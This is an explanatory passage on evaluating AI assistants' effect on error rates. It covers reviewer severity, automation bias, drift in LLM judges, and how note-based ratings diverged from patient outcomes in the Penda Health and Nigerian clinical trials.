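Recomputing works best when the new definition is narrower than the old one, because the cases to remove are already recorded. If the office starts counting a new fault, such as an unclear explanation, reviewers will have passed old cases with that fault as correct. Someone then has to reread a sample of the old files, including ones the reviewers passed.

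An office that has the fault codes but not the case files can only partly adjust its old error rate to the new definition. If reviewers stopped at the first error they found, some cases coded as clerical faults, such as a wrong reference number, may also have contained a wrong payment. Removing every case with a clerical code would then make the old error rate too low. A code such as "payment error" also doesn't show whether the payment was wrong by $30 or $300, so the office cannot apply a new threshold unless it recorded the amount.

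If the office kept only monthly totals, it cannot recover the old rate under the new rule and can at best give a range. Suppose staff agree that the dropped fault accounted for between 0 and 1.5 points in each group. The false effect could then be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.5 points. Since the recorded estimate is −0.8, the true effect could be anywhere from −2.3 to +0.7 points, before allowing for chance.

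CDC responded to the break by starting a new baseline in 2015 and advising against comparing the new ratios with those from earlier years. An office that restarts its series on launch day loses its "before" period, so it can use neither the trend projection nor difference-in-differences. If it chose at random which teams got the assistant, it can still compare the two groups after launch under the new definition, but it cannot use earlier error rates to adjust for chance differences between them.

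## When the reviewers change

An office can start counting errors differently without changing its written definition, because some reviewers apply the definition more strictly than others. In the invented benefits office, somewhat less careful checking could account for the entire apparent drop in errors after the assistant was introduced.

Say the six assisted teams got 9.07% of their cases wrong in month 24, and would have got the same share wrong without the assistant. If reviewers never mark a correct case as an error, the recorded rate depends only on their catch rate:

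with a catch rate of 75%: 9.07 × 0.75 = 6.8%

with a catch rate of 66%: 9.07 × 0.66 = 6.0%

The trend projection and difference-in-differences both estimate that the recorded error rate would have been 6.8% without the model, and the office recorded 6.0%. About 272 of the 3,000 checked cases were wrong. Reviewers would have found 204 of them at the higher catch rate and 180 at the lower one, so the whole estimated effect could come from reviewers missing 24 more errors.

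Difference-in-differences does not remove the problem if the catch rate fell only on the assisted teams' cases, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 80% to 70%. If it had fallen from 75% to 66% for all 12 teams, the comparison teams' recorded error rate would have been 6.3% instead of 7.2%, and the estimate would have been close to zero.

When reviewers start missing more errors, the cause determines whether this affects only one group of cases or both the assisted and unassisted groups. New reviewers may have joined. If recruits who catch 57% of errors check half the cases and veterans who catch 75% check the rest, the average is 66%. Or the same reviewers may have become less careful, perhaps because a backlog built up. If the office draws all its reviewers from one pool and assigns them cases at random, both changes are spread across the two groups and mostly cancel in the comparison.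 But reviewers may also be less critical after reading the model's draft or explanation. They see those only in assisted cases, so this effect stays in the estimate even if the office pools its reviewers and randomly chooses which cases get the assistant.

### Two reviewers, one AI interviewer

Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer shows how a change of reviewers can affect a real record of scores. The agent conducts live video interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. They scored each interview on nine aspects, such as latency (the agent's response time) and whether the video froze, and the researchers averaged the nine scores into one index. Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and took about half of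 each later batch. A third reviewer helped with one batch.

On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The batch an interview came from explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers it rose by 0.102.

The adjustment rests on a short equation:

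score = θ(t) + γ(r) + noise

Here θ(t) is the agent's reliability in batch t, and γ(r) is the severity of reviewer r, which is negative for a strict reviewer. The noise covers everything particular to one interview. Averaging over a batch gives

change in average score = change in θ + change in (each reviewer's share × that reviewer's γ) + noise

A worked alone on 9 May, and B scored 43% of the batch on 10 August. This change in reviewers lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Over the same period, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by 0.13.

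The analyst can split a score this way because the reviewers overlap. Within a batch, A and B judged the same agent in the same fortnight, so the gap between their averages measures the difference in their severity, provided neither was given harder interviews. A's scores in different batches then show how the agent changed, on a single scale. If A had left on the day B arrived, a drop of 0.79 could have meant a stricter reviewer or a worse agent, and more interviews would not have shown which. Not every pair of reviewers has to overlap, since A and C can be compared through B.

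B's strictness varied by question, so subtracting a single number for it would not have been enough. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but hardly differed on whether the video froze, which leaves less room for judgment. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging 2.2 percentage points fewer of them in the same batches. The raw critical-failure rate fell by 1.16 points a month, but the adjusted rate fell by only 0.78, a decline that could be chance. This result is more worrying for an office that counts errors, because a lenient new reviewer made the agent appear to improve faster than it did.

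The equation also assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. In the nine batches that A and B shared, the gap between them on the index ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito consider the assumption good enough for measuring a trend over months but not for judging a single batch. As a check, they used A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, and found a rise of 0.124 a month.

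Neither method can detect a drift that all the reviewers share. If A and B had both become more forgiving over the summer, the adjusted index would have risen just as it would if the agent had improved. A change in who was interviewed would look the same, and the firm's candidates did change. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The scores also can't show whether A or B was right about the agent, only how its scores changed on each reviewer's scale.

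Reviewers who choose between ordered categories, such as "serious error", "minor error" and "no error", need a different form of the equation. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log [P(c + 1) ÷ P(c)] = θ(i) − ρ(r) − δ(d) − τ(c)

P(c) is the probability that the reviewer chooses category c, and P(c + 1) is the probability that they choose the next better category. θ(i) is the quality of the item, ρ(r) is the reviewer's severity, δ(d) is how hard it is to score well on the aspect under review, and τ(c) is how hard it is to move up from category c. If one reviewer's severity is 1 higher than another's, their odds of choosing the better of two adjacent categories for the same work are the other reviewer's odds divided by about 2.7. This model needs overlapping reviewers just as much.

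### How long a reading stays useful

Even a perfectly adjusted score describes the agent as it was when the interview took place. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly such a reading goes out of date. Leaving out changes around the firm's three software releases, they found that the index moved by a typical 0.086 standard deviations a week. If those weekly movements are random, their variances add up, and the uncertainty s weeks after the last batch has variance

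P + q × s

where P is the variance of the last estimate and q is the variance added each week, 0.086² or about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply a P of about 0.003. They then asked when this uncertainty would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around a release, 0.20 standard deviations:

s = (0.20² − 0.003) ÷ 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

After about five weeks without reviews, in other words, the firm could no longer have told whether a change that large had happened.

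The five-week figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from one to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance well. The index also moved mainly in jumps. One came in late May, seven weeks after the latest release, and once the researchers allowed for it, the remaining movement was consistent with no drift. The cause of that jump might have been a change the firm didn't log, an update the vendor made to the model without changing its name, or different candidates. Five weeks is therefore an estimate for one agent over one summer, and another organisation would need its own.

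Support tickets gave the researchers some evidence that did not depend on the reviewers. From early May to mid-September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which the same users filed through the same system. The number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled, and tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month.

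The trend in complaint tickets fits the adjusted index better than the flat raw one. This is weak support, because any two series that move steadily over the same months will appear to agree, and only some people who have a bad interview complain. The tickets also cannot show that reviewing the agent improved it, since the firm reviewed the whole deployment and had no unreviewed part for comparison.

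### When reviewers see the model's answer

Even experts can be right much less often when they see a wrong suggestion first. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms shown with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the results do not predict what would happen with a real tool.

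Explanations have a less consistent effect. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a study. A larger comparison of seven models used three language models as raters. The most accurate of the seven tended to give the explanations that helped least in telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because of the explanations for their wrong answers. A more accurate assistant could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave ones that are harder for reviewers to find.

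The design of the review form can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and bonus pay had no consistent effect. If the invented office introduced a form that required a written reason for every flagged error, its recorded error rate might fall even if the actual rate stayed the same.

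Seeing the model's output can also help reviewers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw a model's prediction while answering questions from a law school admission test. Those who also saw the model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction. They still overruled fewer than half of the wrong predictions. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes researchers choosing studies for a literature review who noticed, after reading a model's reasons, that they had overlooked relevant studies.

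If explanations raised the catch rate in the invented office from 75% to 84%, reviewers would record the same true error rate of 9.07% as 7.6% instead of 6.8%. An assistant that did no harm would then seem to have added 0.8 percentage points to the error rate. A draft's influence on reviewers can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, so the office has to measure that influence.

An office that grades the model against reviewers' verdicts has a further problem, because the model's suggestions can influence those verdicts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some with a model's suggestions in view. Seeing the suggestions moved people's labels strongly towards them, and the model scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people working unaided.

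### Overlap, old cases and blind review

Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on every batch. The invented office checks 6,000 cases a month across its 12 teams, so double-reviewing a random tenth would add 600 reviews a month. The office should include cases from both groups in that sample, keep some reviewers in place through the launch, and assign cases at random so that no reviewer gets an easier set.

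To find a drift that all reviewers share, the office needs a fixed set of old cases with independently established answers, called anchor cases. Reviewers score these again at intervals. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 66%, the set needs about 400 known errors at each date if the readings are independent. Fewer may be enough if reviewers tend to miss the same errors each time. Most anchor cases should contain errors, because 400 randomly chosen old cases would include only about 40 that do. The office should mix anchor cases into ordinary work unmarked, and replace some of them before reviewers start to recognise them. It also has to update the answers if the law or its own policy changes.

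Anchor cases are better at revealing a problem than at correcting a small estimate. Dividing the recorded 6.0% by a catch rate of 66% gives a true rate of about 9.1%. But if the office measured that catch rate on 400 known errors, its uncertainty adds a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the effect being measured.

Caseworkers wrote all the decisions from before the launch, so those cases also can't show whether the assistant's writing makes mistakes harder to find. The office could test this by planting the same mistake in two versions of a decision, one in a caseworker's words and one in the assistant's, and sending each version to randomly chosen reviewers. If reviewers found 75% of the mistakes in the caseworkers' versions and 66% in the assistant's, that difference would be enough to explain the 0.8 points.

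In a blind review, reviewers aren't told which cases had the assistant or which month each case came from. In month 25, the office could shuffle stored files from months 12 and 24, from both groups, and give them all to the same reviewers. Those reviewers would apply roughly the same standard to every file, so neither new reviewers nor a gradual change in standards could produce the effect. The assistant's style may give some cases away, so the office can ask reviewers to guess which ones had it and check whether they do better than chance.

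The order of a reviewer's steps also matters. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label texts by the attributes of their speakers, annotators recorded their own judgment before they saw the model's. A benefits reviewer could likewise work out the correct payment from the file before opening the decision.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) provides evidence for hiding labels, though its judges were language models. They compared pairs of summaries written by the same language model, but the labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program. With a basic prompt, showing the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of verdicts towards the side the labels favored. People may respond less strongly, or differently, but the office has little to lose by removing the label.

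Offices often report how far reviewers agree, which is a poor substitute for these checks. Suppose two reviewers each mark 6% of the same 1,000 cases as wrong and never pick the same case. They agree on 88% of cases, which sounds good, but two people marking 6% at random would agree on 88.7%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

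For these two reviewers, kappa is −0.06, slightly worse than chance. A high kappa would show that reviewers are consistent, but not that they are right, because reviewers who all miss the same errors agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Correlation is even less useful for this purpose, because it is 1 even when one reviewer scores every case exactly ten points below another.

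### When the reviewer is a model

Organisations increasingly use language models as reviewers. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of a model as a separate reviewer, and other studies from 2026 support this.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so an organisation that chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity. On a second set of essays, in English, the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as that of two trained human raters.

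Severity also shifted in all five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that made the first switch midway through a year would have recorded a sharp decline in its students' writing even if the writing had not changed. Calibrating each version against 100 essays with human scores removed the false decline on average. Averaging repeated scores from the same version makes the score more stable but no less biased.

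Shifting every score by a constant cannot correct all changes between judge versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested judges on research proposals. Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. Zhang and Yang suggest recalibrating if all the scores have shifted together, rescoring the old cases if their ranking has changed, and not using the new version if its scores no longer separate good work from bad.

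They propose about 200 test calls on anchor cases to find out which of these has happened. The calls give only a rough estimate of the size of a shift, because GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on a larger set of proposals.

Anchor cases suit models well, because a model that starts afresh on each case has no record of its previous answer. The number the office needs depends on the change it wants to detect. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, but the smallest, 19 points, took about 100. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a subtler change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchor cases and one rescored for every 20 new items, Li's method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 anchor cases and one rescored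 for every five new items, it detected the change in every run on chatbot responses and in 83% of runs on summaries.

Checking for changes too often with an ordinary test causes false alarms. At the 5% level, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and an analyst who repeats it after every new score runs it hundreds of times. On Li's chatbot data, this practice raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which the judge had not changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold, however often the analyst checks. Li's method raised false alarms in 3% of runs.

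A new prompt can change a judge's verdicts as much as a new version can. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models checked scientific manuscripts for 145 known errors. They caught 12.1% with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when prompted to verify the content. Switching prompts could therefore have nearly doubled a recorded error rate based on their checks, even if the manuscripts stayed the same. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model found 31% of missing steps in chains of reasoning with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains with either prompt. Even reversing the order of the questions made most of the models in *Rating the Raters* (2026) stricter.

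The office should therefore save the prompt and exact model version with every score, and run the old and new judges on the same cases before switching. It may not be able to wait, because providers withdraw models. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study.

Even with its version and prompt frozen, the judge can bias the result if it grades assisted and unassisted work differently. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and its own feedback higher. A judge with that bias would mark fewer errors in the invented office's assisted teams from launch day, and the bias would appear as an improvement in the difference-in-differences estimate. To rule this out, the office has to measure the judge's catch rate and false-alarm share separately on assisted and unassisted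 cases, using answers that people worked out without seeing the assistant's draft or the judge's verdict.

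## Fewer errors in the record, or fewer errors in the work

Reviewers usually judge work by reading what a caseworker or clinician wrote about it, rather than by watching it. Using a language model to draft or check those records changes what the reviewers read. The recorded error rate can then fall without the work improving, even if the same reviewers apply the same standard to every file and don't know which files the model was used on.

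Suppose reviewers in the invented benefits office mark a case as wrong if the payment is wrong or if the file contains too little evidence to support it. Without the assistant, the six assisted teams would have had a recorded error rate of 6.8% in month 24. Say 5.2 points of this were wrong payments and 1.6 points were correct payments with something missing from the file, such as the rent a claimant gave over the phone. The assistant points out the gaps, and caseworkers fill half of them. The recorded rate drops to 6.0%, the figure the office observed, but no claimant receives a more accurate payment.

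Randomly choosing which teams get the assistant would not remove this effect, because files improve only in the teams that have it. Blind review would not remove it either, because the reviewers are right that the files are better. Complete files are useful to the next caseworker and to anyone hearing an appeal, but they don't by themselves support a manager's claim that fewer decisions were wrong.

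A fuller file can also make a tool look worse than it is. If the assistant prompts a caseworker to write down a second job, and the caseworker then forgets to count the wages, reviewers can see an error they would have missed in a thinner file.

Records can differ a good deal from the events they describe. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes 11 clinicians wrote about them. Most issues that patients raised were missing from the notes, and nearly half of the notes contained something the reviewers could not verify. Yet the notes scored above 4 out of 5 on every quality item except thoroughness.

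### Rating visits from the notes

The Penda Health study measured clinical errors from notes. Penda's tool, AI Consult, warns clinicians with a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can leave their decision unchanged. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

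A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. They read the history, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan the clinician had entered, and scored each from 1 to 5. Korom and colleagues counted a 1 or 2 as an error. They also gave two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions for rating visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool in the main study period, which began on 1 March.

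| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where it is hardest to tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't record the answer. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it.

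Visits in the assisted group also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Clinicians may have spent the extra time examining patients or typing. The physicians also found fewer wrong medications in the assisted group, which is harder to explain as better paperwork because prescribing is part of the treatment. But a physician who sees only the note has to judge the prescription against the symptoms the clinician wrote down.

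The models' larger estimates are a further reason for caution. Clinicians revised their notes in response to AI Consult, which is itself a language model, so another language model might rate those notes more favorably than a physician would. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it.

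They also point out that the models agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with each other. Physicians' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). But the models and the physicians read the same notes, so their agreement cannot show whether the notes matched the visits.

### What the coaching rewarded

During the month-long induction period, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, with an interval from 11% lower to 3% higher. Penda then began to track the share of visits that ended with a red alert still showing. It also told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, offered them coaching and recognised those who used the tool well. The share fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed near 40% among the others, for whom the software ran silently.

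The 13% reduction in treatment errors comes from this second period. The published intervals suggest that the difference between the two periods could be due to chance (p is about 0.07), and the reduction in testing errors was slightly smaller than in the first period. If the improvement was real, it reflects the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, because Penda coached clinicians on using a tool that the comparison group did not have.

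The coaching target was also based on the record. A clinician can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by adding a missing sentence, and both count equally toward the target. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red and 34% of those that ended on green. This shows that the alerts were related to the quality of the notes, but it doesn't show how clinicians cleared them.

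OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much the funder's interests could affect the result, but they do not change what the ratings measure.

Penda also called patients eight days after their visit, and about 38% responded. Among those who responded, 3.8% in the assisted group and 4.3% in the unassisted group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the published figures, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, so most patients whose notes contained an error must have recovered anyway.

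### A second trial, with patients' outcomes

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) called for further studies of patient outcomes and said that Penda was already running a randomised trial with PATH, a global health nonprofit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the design or analysis.

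The trial randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool called patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians then independently judged each reported event from a summary that left out the clinician's group.

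This outcome depends much less on the clinician's writing than a rating of the notes does, but some of its components still require judging the care. For a secondary outcome, an expert panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits from the notes. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high as without it for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. All three intervals exclude 1, which would mean no difference.

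Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08). The unadjusted odds ratio is about 1.08, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the result.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

The two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, each group's overall failure rate partly reflects which clinics its patients visited.

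This could happen, for example, if the tool cut failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where failures were more common.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

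The combined rates make the tool look harmful. Comparing patients within each clinic gives the right answer, and Agweyu and colleagues' regression approximates this comparison by estimating a separate level for each clinic.

The regression also estimates a baseline failure rate for each clinician, which allows for the possibility that some clinicians would have had many failures with or without the tool. The raw rate counts every patient equally, so one such clinician with many patients can raise it substantially.

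The uneven spread is a likely explanation for the reversal, but the published tables can't confirm it because they give the number of patients at each clinic and not the number of failures. The estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent results, because the model used pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. If the same figures applied to Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool could be doing anything from preventing about 5,200 failures to causing about 400. The trial therefore did not show whether the tool helps patients or makes no difference.

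Press coverage can easily leave out this uncertainty. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reporter using the raw counts could just as accurately have written that failures rose by 8%.

### Reviewers who had examined the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether people who read notes reach different conclusions from people who have seen the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan and the health worker could then revise it, which produced an unassisted and an assisted plan for the same patient.

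A physician then examined the patient separately and provided the actual treatment. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's care, so the study measures the quality of the plans, not what happened to patients.

Health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnoses for 41%. In 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, and the error rate for assisted plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, with an interval from roughly 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The share of plans that left out a necessary medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

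Three academic physicians, working in pairs, reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients from the written records, including the on-site physician's notes and the test results. The researchers had chosen patients if the on-site physician had rated their unassisted plan as very harmful, or if their two plans had received very different ratings. These 59 patients therefore do not represent all the patients, but they allow a comparison of two kinds of reviewer on the same plans.

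| Effect of assistance on the same 59 patients | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Plans judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

The estimates for the on-site physicians are imprecise, and none is distinguishable from zero. The two kinds of reviewer clearly differed only in which plan they preferred, the last measure.

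Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure accounted for much of the disagreement. The model often led health workers to address it, even though high blood pressure was a low priority in the model's instructions. The academic physicians saw more benefit in this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Alternatively, the on-site physicians may have known from meeting the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. A reviewer who has met the patient has more information but may still be wrong about the value of treatment over many years.

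### The labelling fault

The clinics' software was supposed to show physicians the two plans in random order, but until 25 February 2025 an error meant that the unassisted plan always came first. Physicians tended to judge the first plan more harshly. In the later, correctly randomised data, being shown first lowered a plan's chance of being judged the less harmful one by 7.2 points. Assistance raised that chance by 2.8 points, so the error could have made the apparent benefit in the earlier data more than three times as large.

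When they discovered the fault, Abaluck and colleagues registered a plan to exclude the earlier patients from any analysis of the physicians' ratings. This left 491 of the 660 patients, 450 of whom had complete ratings. They kept all 660 for direct comparisons of the care plans, and all patients with usable results for the laboratory analyses, because these analyses did not depend on the order of the plans.

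Blinding was also imperfect. When physicians guessed which plan was assisted, they were right 58% of the time. They tended to rate a plan more favorably if they believed the model had helped with it, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the weak results. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the estimates.

### What the laboratory tests found

Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The researchers could then check each plan against the result. The table shows the net change in the number of patients whose plan ordered a test, excluding patients with no result.

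| Condition | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | −1 | −22 |
| Urinary tract infection | +1 | +13 |
| Anemia | +1 | +23 |

The model prevented some unnecessary malaria tests, prompted other tests that mostly came back normal, and hardly changed how many cases the health workers would have found. The assisted plans still included no test for 44 of the 49 patients with anemia. A urine test costs about 50 cents, so finding one more infection may be worth 13 normal results. But only 15 patients had a urinary infection and only 15 had malaria, partly because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest improvement in detecting either illness.

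Abaluck and colleagues also examined why the model's advice helped so little. The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought the plan closer.

When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms in place of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Missing information in the notes therefore seems to be only part of the problem. A model that reads only the note can't recover a symptom that nobody wrote down, though it can correct a plan that contradicts the note.

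### Why ratings improved more than outcomes

Better paperwork could explain much of the evidence from Kenya, including the longer notes and the large improvement in history-taking, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all of it. In the second Penda trial, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (interval $0.04 to $0.25), which suggests that clinicians prescribed differently. This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran that analysis after the trial, among several others. There was also no clear difference in correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever.

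The Nigerian results don't fit this explanation well either. More than half of the prescriptions changed, so the assisted plans differed in substance. The reviewers disagreed about whether the changes were improvements.

Real benefits may also have been too small for the second Penda trial to detect. Unless the tool mainly prevented the most dangerous errors, the first study's reduction in treatment errors would lower the treatment failure rate by only about 13%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, even if errors caused every failure. Agweyu and colleagues designed the second trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so a null result was likely even if the first study's ratings reflected real improvements in care.

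Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Much of the disagreement in Nigeria concerned high blood pressure, and treating it prevents strokes and heart attacks years later.

This pattern is older than language models. In an editorial on earlier decision-support software, Sarkar and Samal discuss a review of 122 trials that found modest improvements in how clinicians delivered care. The 30 trials that measured clinical outcomes showed no significant improvement in them. The improvements in care may not have mattered to patients, or the benefits may have been too small to measure, and these results do little to show which.

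Differences in tools and settings explain some of the variation between the studies. Penda's tool gave feedback throughout the visit, while the Nigerian one gave it once, on a finished draft. The Nigerian health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, and they had less training than the physicians who judged them. Penda also coached clinicians in its first study but added no incentives to use the tool in the second. The expert panel in the second trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only a fifth of it.

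These differences can't explain why two kinds of reviewer in Nigeria preferred different plans for the same patients. They also can't explain why ratings in the second Penda trial improved clearly while outcomes did not, since both came from the same clinics and the same tool. The low number of treatment failures is enough to explain that contrast. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to perform better. A better model could produce a larger benefit, but a reviewer who sees only the note would find it just as hard to measure.

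### The cost of measuring outcomes

*Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) describes a trade-off between measuring what clinicians do and measuring what happens to patients. Process measures respond more readily to differences in the quality of care. Outcomes matter more in themselves, but they also depend on factors such as nutrition, poverty and chance. An older editorial, *Assessing the quality of care*, discusses a calculation for two fictional hospitals that differed widely in their use of proven treatments for heart attacks. Even under ideal conditions, their death rates were a poor guide to the difference in care.

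*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the same difficulty in trials of language models. Outcomes that researchers can easily attribute to the model tend to be less clinically meaningful than outcomes such as death.

The number of patients a trial needs depends strongly on how common the outcome is:

patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

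Here p₁ is the rate without the tool, p₂ is the rate with it, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The next table applies this formula to a 13% reduction, the same as the fall in treatment errors in the first Penda study. It multiplies the result by 1.5 to allow for clustering by clinician, as Agweyu and colleagues did in planning their trial.

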